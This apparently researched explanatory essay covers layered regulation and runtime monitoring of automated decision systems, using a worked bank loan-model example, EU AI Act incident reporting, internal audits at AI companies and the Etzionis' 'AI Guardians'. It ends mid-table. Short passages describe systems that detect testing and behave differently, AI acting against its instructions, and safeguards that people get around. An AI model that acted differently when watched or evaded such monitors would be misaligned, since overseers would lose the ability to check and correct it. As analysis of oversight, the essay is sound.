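# Layered regulation and algorithmic monitors: how advanced algorithms are overseen, and the limits of that oversight

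## Algorithms, regulators and monitors: the basic ideas

Under layered regulation of algorithms, several bodies share responsibility for overseeing an automated decision system, from the firm that runs it up to international organisations, and several checks apply to the same decisions. An algorithmic monitor is a program that tracks another system while it runs and reports whether that system follows a stated rule. People propose the two together because software now grants loans, trades shares, removes online posts and operates other software faster than any human staff could review its actions.

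A bank that lends to households, for example, might buy a scoring model from a software developer, who trained it on records of past loans. When someone applies for a loan, the system estimates the chance that they will default and grants or refuses the loan within seconds. The bank's risk department tests the system and keeps a log of its decisions. A national authority oversees the bank and can demand records and impose penalties. An international body sets common standards for national authorities but never deals with the bank directly.

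The European Commission's *AI Act* overview, a guide to the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a firm using such a system, like this bank, will have to monitor it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and, where use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 regulation delayed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but did not change them. Banks welcomed the delay, according to the headline of *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Until December 2027, the bank monitors its loan system by choice or because another law requires it.

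### What makes an algorithm "advanced"

Engineers had used the term "advanced algorithm" for decades before Fotios Fitsilis, a researcher at the Greek parliament, used it in writing about regulation. Fitsilis (2019), in *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms*, starts from the textbook definition of an algorithm as a finite sequence of clear instructions, each of which takes finite effort and time. A cooking recipe is one example. Advanced algorithms are more elaborate, and they drive social networks, trade on stock markets and calculate taxes. Fitsilis also applies the term to machine learning, blockchain and virtual reality, reasoning that all of them rely heavily on algorithms.

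That definition is too broad to be much use to a regulator. Fitsilis's narrower point about responsibility is more useful. With ordinary software, an investigator could usually trace an illegal bank transaction to whoever wrote the faulty code. When a system learns from data, its behaviour depends less directly on its developer, and it becomes unclear whom to hold to account. A better working definition of an advanced algorithm is therefore software, often learned from data, that makes consequential decisions with little human direction. A model trained on ten years of repayments that weighs two hundred details of a loan application fits this definition, while a line of code that rejects every applicant under 18 is an ordinary algorithm.

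The word "often" matters because software can do harm at scale without learning. One of Fitsilis's cases is a fault in a British health service system that stopped invitations to planned mammograms from reaching women in one age group. Reports in 2018 said up to 270 women may have died early, though experts still dispute how the failure happened and whether there was a scandal.

### Rules for algorithms and rule by algorithms

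"Algorithmic regulation" has two meanings, and writers shift between them. Fitsilis uses it to mean rules for algorithms, where the state uses its laws and courts to direct how people develop and use such software. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, in *Algorithmic regulation* (2018), uses it to mean decision-making systems that themselves regulate an activity. These systems continually collect data from the activity and compute what to do, in order to manage risk or change behaviour. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) give the example of the Uber app in *Algorithmic regulation*, a review of later work on the concept. The app measures drivers' compliance so closely, and the threat of exclusion from the platform is so constant, that drivers can hardly break the company's rules in practice.

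Both senses apply to the bank. If the national authority forbids lenders to use ethnicity in scoring, it sets a rule for an algorithm. Customers are subject to rule by algorithm if the bank's software monitors their accounts and cuts the credit limit of anyone whose spending looks risky.

A monitor of the loan system belongs to both categories. Ulbricht and Yeung, following earlier work by Julia Black, divide regulation into three functions: setting standards, gathering information, and intervening when behaviour departs from the standard. A monitor takes over the information-gathering. People still write the rule, and whoever installs the monitor decides whether it may also intervene. The main arguments for automating this function are speed and volume. But regulation by algorithm calls for regulation of that algorithm too, as Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken point out in their chapter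 of *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017). They argue that no algorithm is neutral, since its initial settings and the information available to it both shape its output.

### Before, during and after

Checks on the loan system happen at different times, and testing happens before deployment. The bank can run the model on last year's applications and compare its decisions with how those loans turned out. It can also deliberately give the model unusual cases, because no customer is affected by the results. But once deployed, the model will assess new applicants, who may differ from last year's. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, list two typical ways such testing goes wrong: the testers do not anticipate a failure, or they concentrate on the failures that are easy to test for.

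Monitoring happens during operation, on real applications, while there may still be time to act. Auditing mostly happens afterwards, though auditors sometimes examine a system before launch as well. In a retrospective audit, the auditor reviews a period of past decisions whether or not anyone has complained. An incident investigation also examines past decisions, but it starts from a known harm, such as a refusal that a customer has successfully challenged, and tries to find the cause. Retrospective audits and investigations both depend on the records the bank has kept. If it keeps logs only for the six-month minimum, an investigator handling a complaint in month eight may have no logs to examine.

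Lawyers often use *ex ante* and *ex post* to mean before and after. Fitsilis applies the terms to when the state imposes regulation, relative to some event. A law that parliament passes after a lending scandal is ex post in this sense, even if it consists entirely of tests that banks must run before deployment.

### Seven loan decisions

The vocabulary of monitoring is easiest to learn from an example log. Suppose the bank's one rule is that the system must never lend more than five times an applicant's yearly income. The system records the income the applicant declares. It also obtains a verified figure from tax records and stores it in a separate database that the monitor cannot read. All amounts are in euros.

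| No. | Loan sought | Declared income | Verified income | Outcome | Rule in fact | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | granted | kept | kept |
| 2 | 150,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 | granted | broken | kept |
| 3 | 90,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | refused | kept | kept |
| 4 | 120,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | granted | kept | broken |
| 5 | 210,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | granted | broken | broken |
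| 6 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | granted | kept | kept |
| 7 | 60,000 | (blank) | 30,000 | granted | kept | undecided |

The *trace* is the sequence of events that the system produces in one run, which here is the seven decisions with both income figures. The *observation* is the part of the trace that the monitor receives, which here is everything except the verified income. The *monitor*, or runtime monitor, is the program that divides each granted loan by the declared income and compares the result with five. It reports a *verdict* of rule kept, rule broken, or undecided if the observation contains too little information, as in decision 7. Some monitors return a number instead, such as an estimate of how often the system breaks the rule.

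Decision 2 is a *miss*. The applicant overstated their income, so the monitor passed a loan that is really six times what they earn. Decision 4 is a *false alarm*, because the applicant understated their income and the monitor flagged a loan that was fine. The *miss rate* is the share of violations that the monitor overlooks, here one in two. The *false alarm rate* is the share of proper behaviour that it flags, here one in five. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is one in two in this log because decisions 4 and 5 raised alarms and only decision 5 was a violation.

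The monitor's arithmetic is right in every row. All its errors come from the column it does not receive, so better programming would not remove them. The monitor also cannot calculate its own miss rate, because that requires the "rule in fact" column, which someone has to produce by joining the two databases. In practice, an auditor with wider access does this later, so a bank with a monitor but no audits does not know how good its monitor is.

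### Oversight and control

Laws and company policies use "oversight" and "control" more or less interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood worry that such vague terms could undermine efforts to design or evaluate systems that people are supposed to supervise meaningfully. In their scheme, control is operational and acts before or during the system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterward or at the level of management and policy. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to avoid future ones.

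The loan system can have control without oversight. Suppose the developer builds the five-times cap into the payment software, using the verified income, so that no larger loan can go out. Even if nobody reads the log or asks whether five is still a sensible number after interest rates have doubled, the cap works for the cases the developer thought of. Manheim and Homewood stress that control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge each case in real time. A program can enforce "five times verified income", but it can't enforce "treat applicants fairly" until somebody spells out what that means.

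The reverse is at least as common, I would guess, in any business that takes its paperwork seriously.

An auditor reviews the log every quarter, finds decisions 2 and 5, and reports them to the board, but by then the customers have spent the money. The audit therefore provides oversight without control, but Manheim and Homewood see three uses for it: it gives managers a reason to reduce risk beforehand, helps the firm avoid repeating the failure, and warns other firms. The last two depend on disclosure, which they count as an argument against letting companies settle such cases in secret.

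A lack of control does less harm when the bank can undo the error. In Manheim and Homewood's example of bank fraud, staff sometimes catch a fraudulent payment late but still in time to reverse it. A wrongful refusal is harder to repair because, even if the bank reopens the application, the house may have been sold to another buyer.

They also suggest measuring supervision as coverage times detection times remediation. In the seven-decision log, the monitor covers every decision and detects half of the violations. If the bank never acts on the alarm for decision 5, remediation is zero, so the score is zero. This seems a fair score for preventing or repairing harm, but it leaves out the incentives and warnings that make after-the-fact oversight worth having.

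The same monitor can be part of oversight or part of control, depending on how it is used. If it sends a weekly list to the risk department, it serves oversight. If it holds back each suspicious payment, it is part of the bank's control, because it has the power of *enforcement*, meaning that it can block, alter or stop what the system does. The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. Management can document this as an automated line plus separate oversight, or as a single system in which the inspector is a form of control. A credit officer who reviews refusals before they go out can be described in the same two ways. Under either description, an officer who only ticks a box supplies what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer of human oversight".

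### Levels and layers

A *level* is a place in the chain of responsible bodies. For the loan system, the levels are the bank, the developer that sold the model, the national authority and the international body. Fitsilis, who proposes making the EU's network security agency ENISA the European regulator of algorithms, similarly distinguishes global, supranational and national regulation. A *layer* is one of several successive checks on the same behaviour. The cap in the payment software, the monitor, the credit officer's review and the quarterly audit are each a layer.

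Other writers use "level" and "layer" differently. The European Commission ranks uses of AI by how dangerous they are, in four "levels of risk" from minimal to unacceptable. Manheim and Homewood use "layers" for three kinds of supervision, which are technical, sociotechnical and governance, and a check of one kind need not follow a check of another.

The number of layers and the number of levels can vary independently. A bank that runs all four checks itself, without outside oversight, has four layers at one level. If the checks are good, it may catch most bad loans, but nobody outside the bank can verify this or compel it to maintain the checks when they become expensive. Suppose instead that the bank relies only on its monitor and compiles a quarterly report from the monitor's verdicts. The national authority reads the report, and the international body reads the authority's summary. An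 organisation chart would show three levels of supervision, but there is only one layer. Because the monitor passed decision 2, the loan appears as proper in the bank's report, the authority's summary and the international body's files.

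## Regulation in levels: from the firm to the international body

A useful level of regulation has its own source of information or a power that the level below lacks. The two levels that passed on the bank's report about decision 2 had neither. Proposals for regulating algorithms in levels differ mostly in which of the two they give, and to whom.

### Fitsilis's hierarchy

Fitsilis describes a hierarchical mode of regulation, in which a regulator's level determines which legal instruments it can use. These instruments include technology standards, legal frameworks and court rulings. The lowest regulator is national, either a government agency or an independent state authority. The next level up is a supranational body such as an EU agency, followed by a global intergovernmental body.

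A national authority can fine a bank, and a national court can confirm or overturn the fine. EU legislation can bind banks in every member state. A global body has the widest reach but the weakest instruments, because it works mainly through standards, which usually have no legal force until a state or the EU adopts them. Private companies and the non-governmental International Organization for Standardization do much of the drafting. Where no written rule applies, Fitsilis suggests that regulators could also draw on scholarly opinion, customary practice and general principles of law, much as international courts do.

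For Europe, Fitsilis considers a central EU agency with national offices, since each member state has its own legal order. The European Parliament called for an agency for robotics and AI in 2017, but that agency would have supplied expertise and a code of conduct to other authorities without regulating anyone. Fitsilis fears that a wholly new agency would be costly and probably inefficient, and would rather let one grow out of ENISA. National bodies would put EU rules into national law and act as the agency's "eyes and ears", watching for trouble locally.

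### The algorithmic monitor

Fitsilis proposes an "algorithmic monitor" for this task, which relies on reports from the public instead of reading traces as a runtime monitor does. Members of the public report an algorithm, or a whole area, that they think needs regulating. The national body filters and ranks these reports, analyses the more promising ones in depth, and passes the results to a regulator. The regulator studies the cases at the top of the list because it lacks the staff to treat every complaint equally.

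If a regulator receives 5,000 reports about lenders each year and can study only 50, the ranking determines which 4,950 it leaves unstudied. Fitsilis remarks in a footnote that the monitor may itself be an algorithm, which screens the reports and forwards the most "significant" ones to its human operators. If its developers train it on reports that officials took up in the past, it will probably rank familiar complaints high and new kinds of harm low. Officials would not notice, because they would never read the reports it discards. They could reduce this problem with little extra work by also reading a random sample of those reports.

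Harm is harder to oversee when its victims cannot notice it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 equally creditworthy applicants, and a bank's model grants 800 loans in the first and 600 in the second because it gives weight to the postcode. Of the 400 people refused in the second district, 200 would have received a loan if they had lived in the first. None of the 400 can tell whether they are among those 200, because each sees only their own refusal and perhaps a standard letter. Even if a quarter of all refused applicants complain, the regulator gets 50 complaints from the first district and 100 from the second, which could just mean that the second district is poorer. The borrower in decision 2 got the money, and so has even less reason to report anything.

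Two of Fitsilis's own cases involve harms that were hard for the people affected to notice. Women who were never invited to a mammogram could easily not realize it, and Volkswagen drivers had no way to notice that their cars' software cut emissions only during official tests. People who weren't harmed can also help with monitoring. A consumer group, for example, could send the bank pairs of applications that differ only in the address, but someone has to suspect the bank first and pay for the test. Crowdsourcing seems well suited to harms that people can see, such as an unexplained charge or a deleted post. To detect harms that people can't see, a regulator needs access to the decisions themselves.

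### Other designs

Fitsilis discusses legal scholar Matthew Scherer's proposal for a US federal agency with one branch for policy and another for certification. Developers would seek certification before bringing an AI product to market, within a system of liability for damage. Such an agency could look for the postcode effect without waiting for a complaint. Its weakness is that it would assess the loan model before the bank had used it on any applicants. Fitsilis also reports the objection that regulatory bodies stifle innovation because their risk analyses tend to exaggerate dangers and undervalue benefits. This objection gives reason to doubt the quality of an agency's tests, but it applies to regulators at any level that rely on such analyses.

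Sandra Wachter and colleagues suggested a "trusted third party" that would scrutinise the decisions of automated systems. Fitsilis thinks this makes sense only at the national level, since the volume of complaints would overwhelm a supranational authority. Unlike the crowd, the third party can inspect the file. But it still depends on complaints, and an objectionable pattern across a thousand files may not be visible in any one of them.

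Under self-regulation, firms police themselves and answer to a public body. They have the best access to their own systems but the weakest incentive to report what they find. Fitsilis gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board. He expects critics to challenge its independence because Facebook pays its members and supplies its staff, and he doubts that European regulators will support handing such functions to companies.

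These designs can be combined, as they are in the EU. Certification could catch problems that show up in testing, while the third party handles individual grievances and the firm's own staff monitor daily operation.

### The chain the EU built

The AI Act calls the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market the *provider*, and the firm that uses it the *deployer*. For the loan system, the software developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The chain of evidence starts with trace logs, which the system records automatically. The developer must also gather evidence on how the system performs after the sale, known as post-market monitoring, following a plan in its technical documentation. If a serious incident occurs, the developer reports it to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already in use and can order corrections or a withdrawal.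 That authority notifies the European Commission.

The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, these include systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, when the same company or group developed both. The office can inspect premises, demand access and explanations, and impose fines. National authorities still supervise systems that financial institutions provide, so a model the bank built itself would not come under the AI Office.

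The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, also divides oversight between levels. The Commission supervises how very large platforms and search engines handle systemic risks, national coordinators supervise smaller services, and platforms send their moderation decisions to a public database. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the AI Office now also supervises it under the AI Act. Officials are to start with the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits that the platform produces under the Digital Services Act, and the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. But according to the preamble to the amendment, officials may use information from proceedings under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The two teams may therefore not be able to work from the same evidence, even though they belong to the same institution.

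### What applies in December 2026

Most of this chain does not yet bind lenders. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and the final law followed on 8 July 2026. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. Member states had also been slow to set up their national authorities, so some of them lacked a level of the hierarchy.

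| Duty | Who has it | Position for the loan system in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs | developer and bank | starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Monitor the system in use | bank | starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Post-market monitoring | developer | in force, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |
| Report serious incidents | developer | in force, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |
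| Market surveillance | national authority | in force for those rules that already apply |

The two "probably" entries need explaining. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for incident reporting. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments do not change the start date of any duty they do not address. But incident reporting covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a loan model as high-risk apply from 2 December 2027, so the developer seems to have nothing to report before then.

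A system already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type. A developer that sells its loan model to one bank in November 2027 could therefore still sell the same design to others in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private banks have no final date. This gives developers a reason to launch early and avoid redesigning a model, even if the redesign would make it fairer.

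Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only gained time. The delay also has a drawback for people who want the strict rules, because it postpones the evidence on whether they work.

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Developers of the most capable ones must already report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. However, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

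### One faulty model on its way up

Suppose it is 2028, all these duties apply, and a bank has bought a new loan model whose use of postcodes excludes applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives almost exactly this case as an example of a reportable incident.

Somebody at the bank has to discover the bias first. The logs contain postcodes and refusals but probably not ethnicity. Since the 2026 amendment, the European Union has allowed deployers to process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but under the same article they have no obligation to look for it. The developer must examine its training data for bias, but it does not have data on the bank's applicants. If the bank does investigate, it may not share the sensitive data with anyone else and must delete it once it has corrected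 the bias. These privacy rules are reasonable, but they mean that the developer receives a conclusion it cannot check and that an investigator who arrives a year later may find the evidence gone.

Then the bank must decide whether it has found a "serious incident". Under the draft guidance, interference with fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and "on a large scale", so that minor cases don't overwhelm the authorities. Suppose ten banks use the model and each wrongly refuses 30 people a year. Each bank may think its own problem is not large-scale, although the total is 300. The developer could see this if its post-market monitoring combined data from all ten. It is still unclear how much data developers will collect from their customers, because the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin, to issue guidance and a template for the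 monitoring plan.

Once the bank has identified an incident, it informs the developer and then the authority, within 24 hours as the draft interprets the rule. If the developer does not respond within another 24 hours, the bank takes over its reporting duties. The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the remaining deadlines. The developer must report as soon as it has established that a causal link is at least reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the bank became aware of the incident. The limit falls to two days for a widespread infringement, such as one operator following the same unlawful practice in three member states at once. The authority then has seven days to take measures. The process should therefore take about three weeks from awareness to action, but there is no limit on the time between the first wrongful refusal and awareness.

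Because repairs can also destroy evidence, the developer must tell the authorities before altering the model in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft, such alterations include overwriting training data and changing log files.

The authority must next inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, which would be the natural expert on this case. The equality body asks the market surveillance authority for the AI Act documentation, and the authority may have to request it from the bank or the developer. The equality body keeps any direct powers that other laws give it. Meanwhile, the authority notifies the Commission, even if it has taken no action itself. The draft's only text on what the Commission does next is an unfinished line about an alert system for other authorities. A bank abroad that uses the same model may therefore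 first hear of the fault from the developer. At the global level, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor. The EU tries to align its reports with this monitor, but the OECD cannot inspect a bank.

The route is different if the developer is an AI company that built the loan system on its own general-purpose model. As the amendment is worded, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the national authority would supervise the bank. The developer would report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the developer is based. If that country is Ireland and the refused applicants live in Greece, the Greek authority depends on the bank for that information. The Greek authority can ask the AI Office to step in, and the office has up to four months to reply.

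Decision 2, the loan of six times the applicant's income, would not enter this chain. Under the AI Act, providers that are financial firms report only violations of fundamental rights, and excessive lending is not in itself such a violation. They report major IT failures to financial supervisors under a separate law, but a monitor passing an oversized loan is not such a failure. The bank's auditors or a financial supervisor may find the loan, but nobody has a duty under the AI Act to report it.

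### When to set a rule and when to check it

Incident reports come after the harm has occurred. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) ask whether a regulator could act earlier, and they distinguish the timing of a rule from the timing of the check.

In one model, regulation is a game between a regulator and a firm, with a lender as the main example. After seeing training data *τ*, the lender chooses a policy *f* that grants or refuses credit based on an applicant's features. Only after deployment does it learn the state of the world *θ*, which covers who applies and how the economy affects repayment. An unregulated lender picks the *f* with the highest expected profit given the training data, E[Π(*f*, *θ*) | *τ*]. The regulator instead wants to maximise U(*f*, *θ*), which may include fairness or financial stability.

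The regulator can set rules for any of three stages:

- An *ex-ante* rule applies before training and restricts what the lender may learn from. The lender may use only a reduced version of the data, *ψ*(*τ*), for instance with ethnicity removed.
- An *ex-interim* rule applies to the trained model before deployment. The policy *f* must belong to a permitted set, which may depend on the training data.
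- An *ex-post* rule applies to results. A measured outcome *g*(*f*, *θ*), such as the gap in lending rates between two groups, must stay within a permitted range.

(Fitsilis uses "ex ante" and "ex post" differently, so the same rule can carry different labels in the two schemes.)

Ex-ante rules are rigid, and the regulator sets them without knowing what the data contain. A ban on using ethnicity as an input, for example, does not stop a lender from using a postcode that carries much the same information. Ex-post rules are blunt because outcomes depend partly on luck. If the regulator punishes any lender whose defaults exceed 4%, a careful lender that expected 3% may be punished for reaching 6% in a recession, while a reckless one escapes with 3.5% in a boom. Under an ex-interim rule, the regulator avoids both problems by judging whether the policy was reasonable given what the lender knew.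 It can test the model in a simulated recession, or compare its decisions for different groups, before any customer applies. Gillis and colleagues point out that this is hardly possible with human loan officers, because nobody can write out in full beforehand how they will use their discretion.

The main drawback is that checking a complex model may require the training data and specialists who can analyse it, whereas checking a default rate takes only a few figures. The benefit is also smaller when the training data closely resemble the future applicants, because outcomes then contain less noise and ex-post rules become more attractive.

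The regulator can also wait to check compliance with an ex-interim rule. It might require every lender to use a reasonable model but investigate only where something has gone wrong, which saves the expense of inspecting everyone. This gives up the chance to prevent the harm, and it works only if lenders retain the original model and data until the investigators arrive.

Scherer's agency would check models ex-interim. The trusted third party, Fitsilis's crowd and incident reporting under the AI Act all operate ex-post. Trading algorithms, like loan models, have rules for more than one stage. A runtime monitor also works after deployment, but it can support both ex-interim and ex-post rules. It can check that the running model is the one that passed the test and measure the gap in lending rates.

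The analysis applies less well to real regulators because it assumes that regulator and firm both learn *τ* and *θ* and know how the two are related. A real authority starts with neither the training data nor data on the applicants, and has to get both through the chain just described, with all its gaps. Gillis and colleagues include a cost for applying each kind of rule, which captures some of this problem, but no amount of spending can recover data that the bank has deleted. The case for ex-interim checks still holds, and this problem probably strengthens it, since the model and its training data are easiest to obtain before deployment.

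### Levels inside an AI company

Large AI developers, treated so far as a single level, have several levels of their own. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers of the most capable models show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. At the bank, the rough equivalents would be the board, the lending department that uses the model, the risk department and the internal auditors. Signatories must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

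Assurance means giving the board evidence that the other arrangements work. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine whether internal auditors could provide it. Internal auditors report directly to the board, so the managers they audit have less power to suppress a finding. The profession dates to the 1930s and is standard in banking. AI companies already hire outside evaluators to test models for particular dangerous abilities, though the evaluators' independence is a separate problem. Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone gives comparable assurance about a company's governance as a whole, or about whether it follows its own safety framework. Outside checks also largely exclude models that staff use internally before release.

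Auditors could examine the model, the technical systems around it, or the company's governance. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. It also doesn't stop a thief from copying the model. An audit of the surrounding systems would test whether logging, access controls and incident response work in practice. A governance audit examines who can block a release and who can override them. It is cheaper and stays valid for longer, but a company with excellent committees can still have a dangerous model. Gomez and colleagues think combining the audits gives the most resilient assurance, at the highest total cost. Their ratings of cost, friction and durability are judgements, not measurements from companies that have tried these audits.

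The paper also cites a pace of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so an annual auditor could miss three releases between visits. More frequent audits take up more of the time of the safety staff whose work the auditors check. Auditors who can read logs and code provide better assurance, but they also add to the number of people who could leak that material. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal chief auditor could work with outside specialists and give each only the access their task requires.

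The Code requires companies to report the results of these assessments to their board or an equivalent body. Directors can therefore learn from an audit what their managers missed without the AI Office learning anything new.

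## The argument for letting algorithms supervise algorithms

The auditors, officials and complaint handlers in this chain are people, and none of them could read all of a large bank's loan decisions as the system makes them. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016) that software must therefore do some of the work. They proposed "AI Guardians", programs that check whether other AI programs have strayed too far from their guidelines and bring them back if so. The argument has four premises:

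1. AI systems keep learning after launch, so they may drift away from what their programmers intended.
2. They are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow the steps by which they reach a decision.
3. They make many choices without human input, and may even act against their instructions.
4. No unaided person can track all this and judge whether it is lawful, least of all in real time.

The conclusion is that other AI programs have to supply at least part of the oversight.

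Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary bank. African American applicants sue it for refusing them too often. The bank replies that an AI program has made these decisions for three years, and that the bank had barred it from using race or stand-ins for race, such as zip codes. The applicants then show that the bank refused African Americans whose credit scores were at least as good as those of white applicants it accepted. The court now knows that discrimination occurred, but because the law usually punishes deliberate offences more harshly, it also needs to know whether the bank secretly had the program consider race or the program found the pattern in the data by itself. Etzioni and Etzioni think that no expert witness could tell by reading the program, and that the court needs another AI program to examine it.

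### Testing the premises

Many deployed models do not learn in use. If a developer fixes a loan model's parameters before delivering it, the same application gets the same score in March as in January, and tests from before deployment still describe the model accurately. The applicants may change, for instance when a large local employer closes. That is a good reason to keep monitoring, but monthly figures would probably reveal the change soon enough. The developer may also send an updated version, which the bank can test before switching over. The premise holds for systems that learn as they go. Etzioni and Etzioni's favourite example is a driverless car that notices other cars speeding and starts to speed too, but the BBC report they cite for it has the headline "Google's Driverless Cars Designed to Exceed Speed Limit", which sounds more like a decision by engineers.

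Etzioni and Etzioni cite Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, who attributes the opacity of algorithms to deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the scale of the program. A court can order a firm to disclose a secret, and people without technical training can hire an expert. Scale is harder to deal with because, with machine learning, even the programmers may be unable to explain what they have built.

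Even then, people can judge what a system does without knowing how it does it. The applicants in the imaginary lawsuit proved discrimination by comparing decisions, without AI. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan (2017) points out that we regulate people the same way, by observing their conduct and not their neurons. An inspector would learn little from reading a learning system's source code, since discrimination often arises only when the code interacts with the data. Rahwan suggests that auditors could instead feed made-up job applications to a hiring algorithm and see which ones it selects.

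Opacity can hide why an algorithm treats groups differently. In 2015 researchers found that Google showed advertisements for highly paid executive jobs more often to users it took to be men. Google attributed this to advertisers' preferences, and Etzioni and Etzioni say that verifying such a claim would require an AI system. That may be true of an advertising market with millions of bids, but it is less convincing for the bank. If the bank asked its supplier to use race, the evidence is more likely to be in emails, contracts and the list of input data than in the model's parameters.

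Rahwan gives a better reason for automated monitoring. An algorithm may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's emissions software did, so auditors also need to check it continuously under real conditions.

The premise that systems choose for themselves covers very different cases. Etzioni and Etzioni's example is automatic emergency braking, which stops a car without asking the driver, sometimes for no good reason. A braking system can only brake and a loan model can only grant or refuse a loan, but an AI agent, which uses other software to carry out tasks in several steps, can go wrong in far more ways. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, worries most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments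 "at speed and scale". The premise is therefore more important now than it was in 2016. On its own, though, it shows only that these systems need oversight, not who or what should provide it.

The argument depends most on its last premise, about speed and volume. If a bank receives 2,000 loan applications a day and a credit officer needs 15 minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or about 63 officers working eight-hour days. Banks used to work roughly like this, so human approval of every loan is possible, but it gives up most of the savings from automation. In other settings, human review of every item is impossible. Nikhil Rathi (2026), speaking as the FCA's chief executive in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, mentions data sets with a billion rows a day. Someone reading one row per second would need more than 31 years to finish a single day's data.

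People can still review fast decisions afterward. An officer could examine 50 of the bank's 2,000 decisions each day and, within a few weeks, see a large gap in approval rates between two districts. But sampling works badly for rare violations. If two of the 2,000 decisions break the law, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including either. A program that checks every decision would find both, provided it has the right information and can apply the rule. Such review also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm when it follows the decision. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a later article, the Etzionis imagine a child running into the target area of an autonomous weapon when only a machine could call off the strike in time.

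### What remains of the argument

The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that some checking has to be automatic where harm would occur before a person could step in, or where violations are too rare or scattered for people to find in a sample. This justifies a monitor for the loan system, because two unlawful loans a day add up to hundreds a year. But the argument doesn't show that the monitor must itself be AI. People who can't do the checking "unaided" may not need a program that learns, since an auditor could use a database query. The argument also doesn't show that software should write the rule, interpret it in hard cases or decide on the penalty.

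The researcher Ben Green has gathered evidence that people often review badly even when they have time. That would strengthen the case for automation, but it is a different argument from the one about speed.

Etzioni and Etzioni also claim that guardians cost less than human inspectors, which is clearly true for simple rules, and that they are less likely to violate privacy because they have no motives of their own. The privacy claim seems to overlook the motives of the bank that runs the guardian. A guardian that reads every application may also create another copy of applicants' financial records that someone could steal or misuse.

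Their discussion of policing suggests a further drawback. They note that free societies do not want full enforcement of the law, since nearly everyone breaks some rule, and that smart machines make even minor offences easy to detect. They conclude that governments should use guardians to restrain surveillance programs, but the same concern applies to the guardians. If a monitor flags every loan file with a missing initial, the bank has to decide which breaches to ignore. It did not have to make that choice when patchy human inspection left some breaches unnoticed.

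### Five kinds of guardian

Etzioni and Etzioni describe several kinds of guardian, mostly through examples. Applied to the loan system, they come out roughly as follows.

| Kind | What it reads | When it acts | What it may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | the system's data, instructions and workings | after a suspected wrong | explain the cause | finds out why the system called in a cancer patient's loan |
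| Auditor | a body of past decisions | periodically or on request | report a pattern | compares refusals across districts every quarter |
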